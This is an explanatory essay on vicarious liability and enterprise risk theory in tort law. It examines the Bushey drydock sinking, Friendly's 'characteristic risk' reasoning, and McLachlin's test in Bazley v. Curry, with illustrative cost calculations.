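# Enterprise Risk and Employer Liability: Which Harms Belong to an Activity

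## What does it mean to hold an employer liable for the risks of its business?

An employer can owe damages for a wrong that one of its workers commits, even when the employer itself did nothing wrong. For example, a delivery company checks its drivers' records, trains them and keeps its vans in good repair. One of its drivers glances down at a parcel label, runs a red light and breaks a pedestrian's leg. The company owes the pedestrian damages even though nobody can name a precaution it should have taken but didn't.

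Lawyers call this vicarious liability, which means being liable for a wrong that someone else committed, without any fault of one's own. *The Boundaries of Vicarious Liability* (Sykes 1988) notes that an employer's liability for an employee is one of its most common forms. American lawyers call that form respondeat superior, Latin for "let the superior answer". It covers torts, meaning civil wrongs such as careless driving, assault or fraud. It does not ordinarily extend to independent contractors, and an employee's tort must fall within the scope of employment, the range of conduct for which the employer must answer. The van driver's lapse falls within that scope, but knocking someone down in his own car on a Sunday would not. Most of the hard cases lie between these two.

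Enterprise risk theory holds that an enterprise should bear the losses its activity characteristically causes, whether or not it was careless. This gives both a reason for holding employers liable and a way to limit that liability. A characteristic risk is one that the activity creates or materially increases, rather than one people face anyway. The best-known judicial statements of the theory come from an American federal court in *Ira S. Bushey and Sons v. United States* (1968) and the Supreme Court of Canada in *Bazley v. Curry* (1999), but the idea is decades older than either case.

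### Whose fault?

If the delivery company had instead known of the driver's three convictions for dangerous driving, the pedestrian could sue it for its own negligence in hiring him. The political theorist Harold Laski (1916), in *The Basis of Vicarious Liability*, set such cases aside at the start because he thought them easy. An employer is liable for its own conduct when it knowingly hires an incompetent worker, fails to supply proper equipment, or withholds information the worker needs. The same is true when it orders the wrongful act or approves it afterwards.

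Vicarious liability applies no matter how careful the employer was. In 1998, the United States Supreme Court ruled in two cases that employers were vicariously liable for some sexual harassment by their staff, but that in certain situations they could avoid liability by proving they had taken due care. Dalley (2002) objected in *All in a Day's Work* that liability an employer can avoid in this way is not the usual sort of vicarious liability.

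The worker's fault still matters. If the van driver was paying attention and the pedestrian stepped out from behind a bus, there is no tort, so the company is not liable. The doctrine is strict towards the employer but fault-based towards the employee. In the casebook chapter *Modern Strict Liability?*, Witt presents it as startling that students in a negligence course have been studying liability without fault for weeks.

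### Two older tests of scope

Long before anyone offered them a theory, courts had to decide which wrongs by employees made an employer liable. Under the motive test, the employee must have been "actuated, at least in part by a purpose to serve the master", in the words of the Restatement (Second) of Agency, an unofficial but influential summary of American law. A driver who speeds to finish his round meets this test, but one who stops the van to punch an old enemy does not. Sexual harassers almost always fail it too, because they act for their own ends.

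English and Commonwealth courts relied more on a test from the New Zealand jurist John Salmond, who published his textbook on torts in 1907. Under the Salmond test, an employer is liable for acts it authorised and for unauthorised acts that are improper ways of doing authorised ones. *Limpus v. General Omnibus Company*, a case from the 1860s, illustrates the second kind. The company had given its drivers printed orders not to interfere with rival buses, but a driver disobeyed, and the court held the company liable. Mr Justice Willes reasoned that the company had hired the man both to drive and to compete with other buses for fares, so his racing was a forbidden way of doing his job. Willes also worried that if a printed prohibition were enough to avoid liability, an employer could issue one, secretly countermand it and keep the profits.

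Both tests depend heavily on how one describes what happened. Laski discussed a conductor who hits a boy for jumping on his car. The conductor was doing his work badly if the blow is described as keeping order on the car, but doing something no employer authorised if it is described as hitting a child. Laski thought it unreasonable to suppose that the conductor's authority ended the moment he struck the boy. He objected equally to a 1912 decision about a milk cart. A boy on the cart was hurt in an accident, and a bystander climbed up to take him home. The cart started before she had settled, and she fell out and was injured. The court held that the dairy was not liable because its driver had no implied authority to accept help.

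Courts had the most trouble with journeys. In 1834 an English judge, Baron Parke, said that a master is not liable for a servant "on a frolic of his own", but is liable when a servant on the master's business makes a detour. Courts spent the next ninety years asking how long a detour could be before it became a frolic. *Master and Servant*, a law review note from the 1920s, reports a typical case from North Dakota. A truck driver left his route at a companion's request and hit the plaintiff while driving back to it. The appeal court said only that the question was for the jury.

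### From the factory to the street

Part of the difficulty was that nobody could convincingly explain the purpose of vicarious liability. Swain (2019) observes in *A Historical Examination of Vicarious Liability* that judges reappraised the rule in the mid-nineteenth century, when notions of fault were on the rise. A rule that makes blameless people pay fit poorly with those notions. Laski went through the justifications and rejected nearly all of them. The maxim that whoever acts through another acts himself holds only where the employer agreed to the act. The eighteenth-century French jurist Pothier had said that the rule makes employers choose their servants carefully, but in the great majority of cases nobody alleges a careless choice. Lord Bramwell, a senior English judge, told a parliamentary committee in 1876 that he had never been able to see why the law should be so.

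A better reason came from outside tort law. For much of the nineteenth century, English courts held that workers accepted the risks of the job, including the carelessness of fellow workers. Parliament undid this in stages, and the Workmen's Compensation Acts of 1897 and 1906 made employers in specified trades compensate workers injured in the course of employment without proof of fault. American legislatures followed. In 1914 the American legal scholar Jeremiah Smith argued that the principle behind these statutes could not be confined to workplace injuries. Keating (2001), in *The Theory of Enterprise Liability and Common Law Strict Liability*, retells the argument as the beginning of the modern theory. A worker takes part in the business and earns a wage from it, while a passer-by neither chose the risk nor gets anything in return. If justice requires compensating the worker without proof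 of fault, it has even more reason to require the same for the passer-by. Smith himself defended fault-based liability, and concluded only that if the Acts were just, the common law of 1900 was wrong in principle. A reader who was sure the common law was right could use the same argument to conclude that the Acts were unjust.

Two years later, Laski rejected the inference. He doubted that the statutes were meant to shed light on the theory of torts, and he denied that they made employers pay because employers benefit from the work. He saw them as a protection the state had chosen to give. He justified vicarious liability itself on grounds of public policy. Making the employer pay seemed to him the least disturbing way to arrange "a social distribution of profit and loss", and it gave employers a reason to supervise their staff. His account is looser than enterprise risk theory because it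 offers no test of scope beyond the advice that the rule must depend on the facts. He did think it wrong to hold a master liable when an honest servant gave way to a chance temptation, especially one created by a third party. This is close to the later distinction between characteristic risk and coincidence, but he did not turn it into a principle.

Young B. Smith disagreed with Jeremiah Smith. Keating treats Young B. Smith's 1923 article "Frolic and Detour" as the point at which the reasoning behind workers' compensation took over vicarious liability. The article begins with a workman who breaks his leg. He has no way of passing the loss on, but an employer who has to bear it can insure, pay a fairly small premium and add a little to the price of the product, so that a great many customers each bear a small part of the loss. He argued that industry injures strangers just as inevitably as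 it injures workers, so the justification for compensating workers also applies to strangers.

From this he drew a new test of scope. A court should first ask whether the conduct of the employer's business contributed to the employee's act. If it did not, the employer is not liable. If it did, the court should ask whether the act was probable, given what the employee was actually hired to do. The purpose of the particular act does not matter. Smith's example was the chauffeur who slips off on an errand of his own. Drivers are known to do this, and they do it because someone has sent them out with a car. Private excursions are as probable a result of employing drivers as speeding is, so the enterprise should bear the risk of both. On that reasoning, the North Dakota truck driver's employer would have a weak defense.

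Smith wrote of "inevitable" losses and "probable" conduct; "characteristic" is the term from *Bushey*, which Keating reads back into Smith. The difference matters a little, because conduct can be probable without having much to do with the business. Smith has to rely on his first question, whether the business contributed to the act, to exclude such conduct. That question excludes little, because a job contributes to almost everything an employee does during the day.

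### Foresight of two kinds

*The Law of Torts*, a 1956 treatise by the American professors Fowler Harper and Fleming James, points out that "foreseeable" has different meanings in negligence and respondeat superior. In negligence, it describes a harm that should prompt a careful person to take a precaution, while in an employer's vicarious liability it describes a harm that a long-run activity is likely to produce despite all reasonable precautions. *Bushey* later adopted this distinction, along with the remark, which Keating quotes, that the proper test is much closer to the one in workers' compensation than to the one in negligence.

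Some invented figures make the difference plain. Let the delivery company make a million trips a year, and let the chance that a driver's lapse injures someone on any one trip be 1 in 200,000. The company should then expect

1,000,000 × 1/200,000 = 5 injuries a year,

and the probability of a year with none at all is about e⁻⁵, or less than 1 per cent. Now suppose that a second crew member in every van would halve the number of injuries, at a cost of £12 million a year, and that an average injury costs £200,000. The precaution saves 2.5 × £200,000 = £500,000. No court would call the company careless for declining to spend £12 million on that. So the five injuries are, on the company's side, blameless, and they are also about as foreseeable as next year's fuel bill.

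Negligence depends on what an ordinary reasonable person would have expected to follow from a piece of conduct. *The Foreseeability Factor in the Law of Torts*, a law review article, describes that expectation as general experience, a mixture of knowledge, hunches and common sense that marks certain harms as probable. Nobody could have predicted that a particular driver would hit a particular pedestrian on a particular afternoon, but enterprise risk theory doesn't require such a prediction because it concerns the whole activity over time and kinds of harm.

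Keating draws from this a moral contrast between fault liability and enterprise liability, a form of strict liability. Fault liability makes people answer for injuries from risks they should never have imposed, while enterprise liability covers the accidents that still happen when everyone imposes only reasonable risks. The dispute is about who should bear the burden of those accidents. Under a pure fault rule, it falls at random on whoever the activity happens to injure.

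Long-run foresight is not a sufficient test, though. An employer of 5,000 people can predict that a few of them will commit burglaries at the weekend, and with good enough statistics it could say roughly how many. Those burglaries are foreseeable in the same sense as the five road injuries. The difference is that delivering parcels causes the road injuries and, so far as anyone knows, has no effect on the burglaries.

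### Created, profited from, absorbed

People who defend the employer's liability often say together that the enterprise created the risk, that it profits from the risk, and that it can best absorb the loss. Dalley separates the first two claims in a later article, *A Theory of Agency Law*, which holds that the employer should bear the foreseeable consequences of acting through others both because the employer voluntarily created the risk and because the employer benefits from the choice that created it. The three claims support one another in an ordinary van accident, but in other cases some hold without the others, and each plays a different role in justifying liability.

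Of these reasons, only the enterprise's creation of the risk picks out particular harms, distinguishing the crash from the weekend burglary. It also requires judging which activity an accident belongs to, and accidents tend to happen where several activities meet. Keating illustrates this with product liability. A steak knife cuts its owner because it is sharp, but the owner bought it to be sharp, so the injury counts as a cost of using knives. When a car's soft frame collapses on a passenger, the cost belongs to the maker, because nobody needs a car frame to be soft. The product helped cause the injury in both cases, so causation alone does not settle which activity the injury belongs to.

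Profit connects an employer to its employee more than to any particular harm. A delivery company profits from its driver's labour all year, even in a year when he commits a burglary, so a court cannot use profit to decide which of his wrongs the company should answer for. Profit is a reason why the company may not complain about paying for harms that already qualify on other grounds. Some employers, however, make no profit. When the Supreme Court of California held a city liable for abuse of police authority in *Mary M. v. City of Los Angeles* (1991), it referred instead to the substantial benefits that the community draws from lawful policing. If benefits count as well as profits, customers, suppliers and staff also share in them. Keating accepts this. He argues that accident costs should be spread among everyone who gains from the enterprise, including its owners, rather than concentrated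 on the employer, and he expects firms to shift much of the cost to the other beneficiaries.

Douglas (1929), who later sat on the United States Supreme Court, wanted to examine vicarious liability from the standpoint of an administrator of risk, and held that one cannot settle the victim's right to compensation without measuring what each party can bear. But the capacity to absorb losses sometimes weighs against holding the employer liable. If a self-employed roofer's apprentice drops a tile on a bank's car, the bank and its insurer can absorb the damage far more easily than the roofer can, yet few people would conclude that the roofer owes nothing. The reasoning is also hard to limit. The Supreme Court of Oregon balked at it in 1965, in a case about defective goods, because it seemed to call for strict liability wherever a loss could be distributed. Laski had already said that the reason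 for charging companies was not their ability to pay. The judges in *Bushey*, whose opinion Witt reprints, agreed that being better able to afford the damages is not enough by itself to make a defendant legally responsible.

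## Why was the United States liable for a drunken seaman's act in Bushey?

*Bushey* arose from the sinking of a drydock in Brooklyn on 14 March 1963. The victim was a shipyard company with money of its own, and the defendant was the United States, whose Coast Guard makes no profit. Arguments based on the employer's profit or the victim's poverty were therefore of little use, and the judges needed another reason to hold the government liable.

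### Three wheels on a drydock wall

A floating drydock is a hollow platform with high walls. Its operators flood its tanks to sink it low enough for a ship to sail in, then pump them out to raise the ship. On 28 February 1963, the Coast Guard cutter *Tamaroa*, a little over 200 feet long, entered a wooden floating drydock at the Ira S. Bushey & Sons yard. Workers removed her drive shaft and opened her hull. Her crew kept living aboard because the government's contract with Bushey gave them access to the ship at all times, on the understanding that they would not interfere with the work. To reach their bunks, they passed a guard at the gate, crossed the yard, climbed a ladder to the top of a drydock wall and walked along it to a gangway.

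The trial judge in *Ira S. Bushey & Sons, Inc. v. United States*, Weinstein (1967), described the night almost minute by minute. Seaman Lane came back drunk from shore leave shortly after midnight. On the drydock wall he turned three heavy wheels about twenty times each, which opened the valves to the tanks on one side. At 12:11 the quartermaster logged him aboard and noticed that he was "loose". Lane mumbled that he had "turned some valves" to one crewman, who took it for a joke. A second crewman, on engineering watch, cut him off and walked away. Water appeared in the dock at 12:20. By 12:30 the ship was listing and the crew had orders to go ashore. Someone woke the captain at about 12:35. At 12:50 the ship slid off her blocks and fell against the dock wall.

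Nobody was killed or injured. Bushey claimed $750,000 from the government for the drydock, and the government claimed twice that from Bushey for the ship.

Before the incident, Lane had an unblemished record and a superior efficiency rating from his captain. A court-martial sentenced him, and the Coast Guard discharged him after he served his sentence. He then disappeared, and neither judge learned why he had turned the wheels.

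### The trial judge's reasons

Bushey first tried to show that the ship's crew had been careless. Weinstein agreed that the man on engineering watch should have been more alert, but thought a quicker reaction would probably not have saved the dock. The captain had given no special order against touching Bushey's equipment, but Weinstein also doubted that reasonable measures would have stopped Lane. He wrote that officers need not lead sailors back to their ship "by the hand", and that precautions strict enough to prevent such an aberration would have demeaned the whole crew. Bushey therefore had to rely on vicarious liability, which depended on whether Lane had acted within the scope of his employment.

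Maritime law governed that question, and federal judges largely make maritime law themselves. Weinstein used this freedom to criticize the motive test, which asks whether the employee meant to help his employer. He argued that courts had come to justify employer liability as a deliberate allocation of risk, so the employee's motive hardly matters. He preferred to ask whether the conduct was a risk of the employer's business, but he did not think this question very helpful, because the answer depends on which risks the law has reason to put on employers.

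He therefore went straight to those reasons. The loss could stay with the victim or pass to the employee or the employer. Employees can seldom pay, so charging only the employee usually leaves the loss with the victim. He gave several reasons for choosing the employer over the victim. The employer selects its workers, and it may prevent harm by training them, supervising them, testing them psychologically and treating them considerately. It also put the worker where he could do the damage. A shipyard such as Bushey has no comparable control, because trying to vet its customers' crews would soon get it into trouble with the unions and the customers. Finally, employers can usually bear a loss better than the people their workers injure, and can insure more cheaply. He called Bushey's substantial resources "fortuitous" and did not want the rule to depend on them.

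The argument from selection and supervision is hard to reconcile with the judge's own findings. He had just held that no reasonable supervision would have stopped Lane, and that no selection procedure would have rejected a man with a perfect record. The argument from Bushey's lack of control is stronger, because it holds whether or not the Coast Guard could have done better. But it covers only the sailors, since Bushey owned the valves and had left them unlocked.

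The government emphasized those valves and the drydock's age of fifty years. Weinstein did not think Bushey careless, because the system had worked well for a long time and the yard could reasonably assume that trained seamen would leave a drydock's controls alone. He also held that the danger of some crew member damaging Bushey's property was inherent in the arrangement. The two findings are consistent because they rest on the two kinds of foresight that Harper and James distinguished. A careful shipyard would not have expected this sailor to sink its dock that night, but anyone who lodges a ship's crew in a working yard for weeks should expect some damage.

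Weinstein held that Lane's leave had ended and he was back within the scope of his employment by the time he was alongside the ship. His second ground was that once the quartermaster had logged him in, Lane was a crew member with a duty to report a danger he knew about. Lane could have reported it clearly between 12:11 and 12:30, or turned the wheels back a few minutes later, when he had to walk past them to abandon ship. Neglect of a seaman's duty aboard his own vessel falls within the scope of employment on almost any test. The appeal court found it unnecessary to consider this ground and decided *Bushey* on what Lane did on the wall.

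### The drunken boatswain

The government appealed and lost again. In *Ira S. Bushey & Sons, Inc. v. United States*, Friendly (1968) wrote for a three-judge federal court of appeals that upheld the result but rejected much of Weinstein's reasoning. Friendly even disagreed with him about which statute allowed Bushey to sue the government, though this did not affect the question of scope.

The government relied on the motive test, under which it had a good case. Lane's return to the *Tamaroa* served his employer, but nobody had suggested how he could have thought that turning the wheels did. Friendly declined to pretend that Lane had such a purpose, though judges had often done so in similar cases. His example was a well-known opinion by Learned Hand, a celebrated judge of the same court.

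The case arose on a ship lying in a port on the Congo River. Her boatswain, the foreman of the crew, came back from shore very drunk a little before midnight. He chased the carpenter into the lavatory, raged about the mess room, then went into the crew's quarters and hit a sleeping seaman in the face with a wooden bench, shouting at him to get up and "turn to", an order to start work. The seaman was not due on watch for another half hour. The trial judge dismissed the seaman's claim against the shipowner.

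Hand (1936), in *Nelson v. American-West African Line*, reversed the dismissal. He accepted that an employer is not liable for acts an employee intends purely for his own ends, but reasoned that an employee may vent his anger and still mean to further his employer's business. The boatswain had authority to call any seaman to any work at any time. If he meant to rouse the plaintiff for duty, his conduct was attributable to the shipowner, however foolish it was. The words "turn to" were some evidence that he did. Hand held that a jury could find that the boatswain meant to serve the ship, though he conceded that an inquiry into "the tangled mazes of a drunken boatswain's mind" might be beyond a jury's powers.

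Friendly compared the two drunken seamen. Each had returned to his ship from a night ashore and done harm for no good reason, yet under the motive test the boatswain's employer might have to pay and Lane's would not. If the boatswain had not shouted two words over a bunk when he swung the bench, his victim would probably have had no claim. Friendly thought a doctrine that produced such different consequences reflected "a wholly unrealistic attitude" towards the risks of operating a ship.

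He then disowned earlier decisions in which his own court had refused to go further than *Nelson*. One relied on *Davis v. Green*, a 1920s Supreme Court case about a railway engineer who shot his conductor. Friendly agreed with a dissenting judge on another court who predicted that the Supreme Court would no longer follow *Davis*. This was bold for a lower court, and most American courts did not join him. Geistfeld (2024) reports that courts still rely on the employee's motive.

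### Locks on the valves

Friendly did not think the motive test's failings were enough to justify a wider rule, and Weinstein's policy reasons did not persuade him. He mainly criticized the claim that wider liability would allocate resources better. He followed Guido Calabresi, the leading economic theorist of accident law, in holding that placing a cost on an enterprise helps only if there is some reason to believe the enterprise will respond by considering how to prevent a recurrence. Friendly doubted that liability would lead employers to screen their workers more closely.

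Friendly's best argument came from the facts of the case. Most modern drydocks had automatic locks that prevented unauthorised use of the valves. If the old rule left the loss with drydock owners, their insurers might press them to fit such locks. If shipowners bore the loss instead, drydock owners would have less reason to fit them. The economist Ronald Coase had pointed out that parties can bargain, so shipowners might in theory demand locks from the drydocks. Friendly mentioned this possibility in a footnote but thought it unlikely in practice.

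He did not explain why, but some invented figures suggest a reason. Suppose that unlocked valves lead to one sinking every hundred years, that each sinking does $750,000 of damage to the dock, and that locks cost $3,000 a year. The expected loss is

$750,000 / 100 = $7,500 a year,

so a dock owner who bears it will fit locks and come out $4,500 a year ahead. Now put the loss on the shipowners, and suppose that fifteen ships use the dock each year. Each ship carries an expected loss of $7,500 / 15 = $500. The yard could offer locked valves for an extra $200 a visit, which would cover their cost, and every shipowner would gain by accepting. But this would happen only if shipowners knew about the valves and gave some thought to a risk of 1 in 1,500 when they chose a yard.

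The government's conduct supports Friendly's doubt. Judging by the two sides' claims, its ship was worth more to it than the dock was to Bushey, yet it chose a yard with hand-operated, unlocked valves. A finding that Bushey had been careless would have given drydock owners some reason to take precautions, but Weinstein had already refused to make one.

On this argument, an economist who had to choose a single party to bear the loss might well have chosen Bushey. Friendly gave judgment for Bushey anyway, so his version of enterprise risk theory cannot depend on the claim that liability reduces accidents, whatever the merits of Calabresi's reasoning in other settings. Friendly also accepted that wider liability would at least spread the losses of the many victims who cannot insure, but he did not think that a greater ability to pay was enough to justify liability.

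### A sentiment and a vegetable warehouse

Friendly wrote that respondeat superior rests less on policy than on a "deeply rooted sentiment" that a business cannot justly disclaim responsibility for accidents characteristic of its activities. Damage by sailors returning drunk is characteristic of running a ship. The motive test fails because an employee's motive has little to do with whether an accident is characteristic of the employer's activity.

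To explain how a worker's private failings can belong to the employer's activity, Judge Friendly quoted a workers' compensation case. Bridges was loading vegetables onto a truck at a grocery company's warehouse, and his supervisor, Downey, kept calling him "Shorty". Bridges objected, and when Downey went on, Bridges called him a vile name. Downey punched him and broke his upper jaw. The company's insurer argued that this was a personal quarrel, pointing out that the two men had bantered for about two months over whose watch was better.

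Rutledge (1940), in *Hartford Accident & Indemnity Co. v. Cardillo*, upheld the award to Bridges. He reasoned that people bring their tempers and their "tendencies to carelessness and camaraderie" to work along with their skills, and that work brings them together, causes friction and creates occasions for fooling about and flaring up. The resulting risks are inherent in the working environment. Friendly's quotation omits two sentences from the middle of the passage, in which Rutledge said that work could not go on if men became automatons and that "'Old Man River' is a part of loading steamboats". The omitted sentences matter to the argument because an employer that cannot hire people's labour without their temperament has no good ground for treating that temperament as someone else's responsibility.

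The passage came from workers' compensation law, and Rutledge had stressed how that law differed from tort. The compensation Act created a presumption in the worker's favour, and he thought it was meant to discard tort ideas such as contributory fault and the independent intervening cause. The Act also denied compensation when the worker's intoxication was the sole cause of his injury, so a covered worker who drank as Lane did and fell off the drydock wall might have received nothing.

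Friendly also cited two California Supreme Court decisions from the 1940s to support carrying the idea into tort. One held an employer liable for its worker's attack on a subcontractor's employee on the same building job, and the other held an employer liable for its truck driver's assault on a motorist in a traffic dispute. He relied as well on Harper and James's comparison with workers' compensation.

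Friendly did not adopt the compensation test in full, however. Rutledge's court had dropped the requirement that a job expose the worker to some special danger, and it had upheld an award for a newspaper solicitor who fell for no known reason while crossing a street for work. Rutledge thought it was enough that work brings a person within range of a danger, even one that everybody in the street shares. Friendly kept the special-risk requirement for harm to outsiders, and his limits on the rule depend on it.

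### Where the liability stops

Friendly thought it was enough to foresee that crew members crossing the drydock might do damage, carelessly or on purpose, for example by shoving a Bushey employee or kicking property into the water. He added that courts had noted sailors' drinking ashore in cases "too numerous to warrant citation". Given these risks, it did not matter that nobody would have foreseen Lane's precise act of turning the valves.

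Whether the harm was foreseeable depends largely on how broadly one describes it. "Damage to the drydock by a passing crew member" was easy to foresee, but "a sailor opening the valves with sixty turns of three wheels" was not. Laski had found the same difficulty with the conductor who struck a boy. Friendly had a reason to choose the broad description, because he was considering what harm an employer could foresee over the long run. But he gave no rule for how broad the category of harm may be, and "harm by a drunken sailor" would also be a category.

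Friendly ruled out that description with three examples, two of them borrowed from Weinstein. The government would not have been liable if Lane had set fire to the bar where he had been drinking, or if he had caused an accident in the street on his way back. In such places, Friendly said, an employee does not create risks different from those of the community in general. Nor would the government have been liable if Lane had recognised the shipyard's guard as his wife's lover and shot him, because the killing would have arisen from his domestic life and the two men would have met on a drydock only by chance.

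The bar example is weaker than it seems, because if sailors are unusually prone to drink as a result of the lives they lead, sending a ship's crew ashore in Brooklyn makes fires and fights in nearby bars a little more likely. Friendly could answer that a bar faces drunken customers every night, whoever employs them, whereas hardly anyone but a visiting crew walks along a drydock wall at midnight. That answer measures the sailor's risk against the ordinary level of risk in each place, and the outcome of the case depends on choosing that baseline.

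The shooting is a different type of exception. Friendly excluded it because of the reason for the killing, even though it would have happened inside the yard, on the route the government had insisted its men be free to use, and the job would have provided the opportunity. Employees' motives therefore still matter under his rule, but in a different way than under the motive test. An act on the drydock falls within the scope of employment unless it came wholly from the employee's private life. *Cardillo* contains a similar limit. Rutledge would have refused compensation where influences from entirely outside work had overpowered the pressures of the job and the job had not substantially magnified them.

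The two rules therefore lead to different results when nobody can explain an act, as with Lane's. Friendly held that it was "not shown to be due entirely to facets of his personal life", and that was enough to make the government liable. Lane did not appear at the trial, and if he had testified that his reasons were purely personal, the government might have avoided liability.

Friendly admitted that his rule "lacks sharp contours". In reply he quoted Judge Andrews's dissent in *Palsgraf v. Long Island Railroad* (1928), the best-known American case on how far liability for carelessness extends. Andrews had written that such questions are matters of expediency and fair judgment, and that the law should aim at a practical rule in keeping with the general understanding of mankind. This reply is incomplete, because employers and insurers want to know in advance what they will have to pay for.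 The comparison with *Nelson* is a better defence. The rule in that case also lacks sharp contours, because jurors must decide whether a blind-drunk man was acting partly out of loyalty to the shipowner, and that is the wrong question.

### Can a sentiment justify a rule?

People have also felt strongly that nobody should pay without being at fault, and that feeling is at least as old as the one Friendly appealed to. A widely shared sentiment shows that many people will accept a rule, which has some value in a court, but it does not show that the rule is right.

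Friendly's argument can be read more charitably as one about consistency. He claimed that respondeat superior rests on this sentiment "even within its traditional limits". The law already made blameless employers pay for careless drivers and, through some strained findings about motive, for violent boatswains. If the best explanation for those results is that the accidents are characteristic of the business, then the same explanation covers Lane's act, and it would be arbitrary to exclude it. This argument has real force against the government, which wanted to keep the old doctrine without extending it, but none against someone who would abolish the doctrine entirely. Answering that critic requires a direct argument that it is fair for the enterprise to pay, and Friendly asserted this without saying much about why.

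A second weakness, specific to this case, is that Friendly's sentence about characteristic accidents gives no basis for choosing between the two enterprises involved, the shipyard and the Coast Guard. Bushey repaired ships whose crews might live aboard and cross the drydock's walls at all hours, so a damaged drydock is as characteristic of its business as it is of running a Coast Guard cutter. The knife and the car frame in Keating raise the same difficulty.

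The government rather than Bushey should bear the loss because the man who turned the wheels was the Coast Guard's, and he was there because the Coast Guard had insisted on it. Weinstein relied on this when he wrote that the government could not demand that its men live in the yard and then disclaim what they did there. Friendly also noted that Lane was on his way to a berth to which the government had insisted on access. This reason does not depend on anyone's sentiments. The Coast Guard brought a source of danger onto Bushey's property for its own convenience, and Bushey had no authority over it. But Bushey did agree to the arrangement and took payment for the work, so it was not a stranger like the pedestrian hit by a van, and a firmer opponent might have argued that the price should have covered the risk.

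### If Lane had been sober

Friendly's opinion mentions drink from its first sentence, which refers to "the condition for which seamen are famed". The court might have decided differently if a sober man had committed deliberate sabotage. Accounts of Lane's state of mind differ. According to the U.S. Coast Guard's official history of the cutter, *Tamaroa, 1943 (WAT/WMEC 168)* (2020), a "disgruntled crewman" opened the valves, but the same history reproduces a former crewman's version in which he was "drunk and disorderly". According to a reader's letter in the magazine Sea History (2008), Lane wondered what would happen if he turned the wheels, and then went to bed. The writer recalled that the court-martial gave a light sentence because it accepted that Lane had not understood the consequences. The letter is weak evidence, because it puts the event in January and differs from the trial record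 in other details. Weinstein, who had heard the witnesses, inferred from Lane's mumbling that he did realise the danger.

If Lane was "disgruntled", as the Coast Guard said, because of a grievance about life aboard, the case for liability is stronger. Rutledge was describing quarrels and resentments that build up at work, and Friendly expressly included intentional damage among the things to expect from a crew crossing the drydock. The result would probably be the same if Lane had been sober and acted out of curiosity. Drink made his behaviour easier to foresee, but Friendly added it as a further consideration after saying that damage by passing crew members was foreseeable. The United States would not be liable for a sober sailor who sank the dock because its owner had cheated his brother, just as it would not be liable for the man who shot his wife's lover.

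The difficult case is a sailor whom a rival shipyard pays to open the valves. He acts for money, which has nothing to do with seafaring, and the rival could just as well bribe a night watchman or one of Bushey's own workers. By Friendly's reasoning about the wife's lover, the government should not be liable. But the sailor would have access to the closed yard only because the government insisted on it, and Friendly wrote that the risk of seamen damaging the drydock as they came and went was "enough" to make it fair for the enterprise to bear the loss. These two passages, from the same paragraph of his opinion, point to opposite results. A court would have to decide how much access matters when the job supplied the access but not the motive.

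## How does Bazley v. Curry decide which wrongs an employer must answer for?

Judge Friendly left open how much access should matter when a job gives an employee the means to do harm but not the motive. That question arose in Canada after a worker in a children's home sexually abused a boy in his care, an act that did nothing to serve the home. In *Bazley v. Curry* (1999), Justice Beverley McLachlin, writing for a unanimous seven-judge panel of the Supreme Court of Canada, held the home's operator liable without fault and set out a test that Canadian courts still apply.

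### A home for troubled children

The employer was the Children's Foundation, a non-profit organisation with two residential homes for emotionally troubled children aged six to twelve. Its staff took the place of parents, supervising the children through the day, bathing them and tucking them in at night, as part of a policy of "total intervention" in the children's lives. The Foundation hired Curry for its Vancouver home after checking on him and being told he was suitable. It did not know that he was a paedophile. Over some months he used bathing and bedtime as occasions to abuse Patrick Bazley. After a complaint about Curry, the Foundation investigated, confirmed that he had abused a child in one of its homes and dismissed him at once. In 1992 a court convicted him on 19 counts of sexual abuse, two of which concerned Bazley.

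Bazley sued the Foundation. Both sides agreed that the courts should first decide one legal question, whether the Foundation was liable even if it had not been negligent. The judges therefore assumed it had been careful and did not examine its checks.

Justice Lowry, who heard the case first, held the Foundation liable under the Salmond test, under which an employer is liable for improper ways of doing authorised work. The Foundation had authorised Curry to put the boy to bed, and he committed the abuse while doing so. The Foundation argued that the abuse was a separate act, not a way of putting a child to bed. McLachlin thought either description could fit the facts, and that the Salmond test gives a judge no criterion for choosing between them.

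### Precedent first, then purpose

Bazley v. Curry sets out two steps for deciding whether an employer is vicariously liable. A judge should first look for earlier decisions that clearly settle the matter. If there are none, the judge should ask whether making the employer pay would serve the purposes of vicarious liability. Judges therefore don't need to apply the new reasoning to cases that were never in doubt, such as a delivery company's liability for a driver who runs a red light.

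McLachlin found no precedent that settled Bazley's claim, but she looked for what the older decisions had in common. In some, the employee had been trying to further the employer's aims, as a careless driver usually is. In others, the work had led to a confrontation in which an employee, such as a bouncer or a man repossessing furniture, hit someone. Neither explanation covers a bank clerk who steals a customer's money, because he isn't serving the bank and nobody provoked him. Yet courts had increasingly held employers liable for such thefts and frauds.

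On McLachlin's account, the employer's enterprise had in every case created the risk that produced the wrong. A business can create such a risk by sending people out to pursue its aims, putting them in situations where quarrels are likely, or trusting them with other people's money. Friendly had made much the same argument from examples of careless drivers and drunken boatswains. The theft cases strengthen the argument because theft, like child abuse, is deliberate, selfish and contrary to everything the employer wants.

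The English Court of Appeal had recently resisted this step when it refused to hold a school authority liable for a teacher who abused a handicapped pupil on a school trip. It reasoned that the abuse was more like a shop assistant's assault on a customer than a clerk's theft. McLachlin thought theft was at least as good a comparison, since a carer who abuses a child and a clerk who robs a client both betray a trust. She also quoted a British Columbia trial judge, who had said that the law should not hold society to a higher standard in looking after its jewellery than in looking after its children.

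### What liability is for

McLachlin followed the torts scholar John Fleming in naming two purposes of vicarious liability, which are to give victims a just and practical remedy and to deter future harm.

Like the trial judge in *Bushey*, McLachlin noted that the wrongdoer can seldom pay, but like Friendly, she did not think the employer's ability to pay was enough to justify holding it liable. She based liability on the risks that the employer's enterprise brings into the community. When one of those risks leads to an injury despite reasonable care, she thought it fair that whoever created the risk should bear the loss. She treated the employer's ability to spread the loss as supporting this argument but not necessary to it.

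McLachlin was more hopeful than Friendly that liability would deter harm. A negligence claim may fail because nobody could have foreseen the particular harm, because the employer followed standard industry practice, or because it took reasonable care when it could have been scrupulous. She thought that imaginative employers could still do a great deal to prevent harm in such cases, and that having to pay regardless of fault gives them a reason to do so. She gave reasons for this view but no evidence that employers had responded in that way.

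Holding the employer liable is fair because the employer introduced the risk, and useful because whoever introduces a risk can usually manage it by changing how the work gets done. Both justifications depend on a real link between the wrong and a risk that the enterprise created or increased, so the test requires one.

### The involuntary insurer

To illustrate a case where the link is missing, McLachlin imagined a man who assaults his wife's lover, a co-worker, in the staff lounge. The example closely resembles Friendly's example of the shipyard guard. She thought that few people would blame the employer and that the employer could have done little to prevent the assault. Making the employer pay would turn it into what she called an "involuntary insurer". Like an ordinary insurer, it would be covering a risk it had no part in creating, but without having agreed to do so or collecting a premium.

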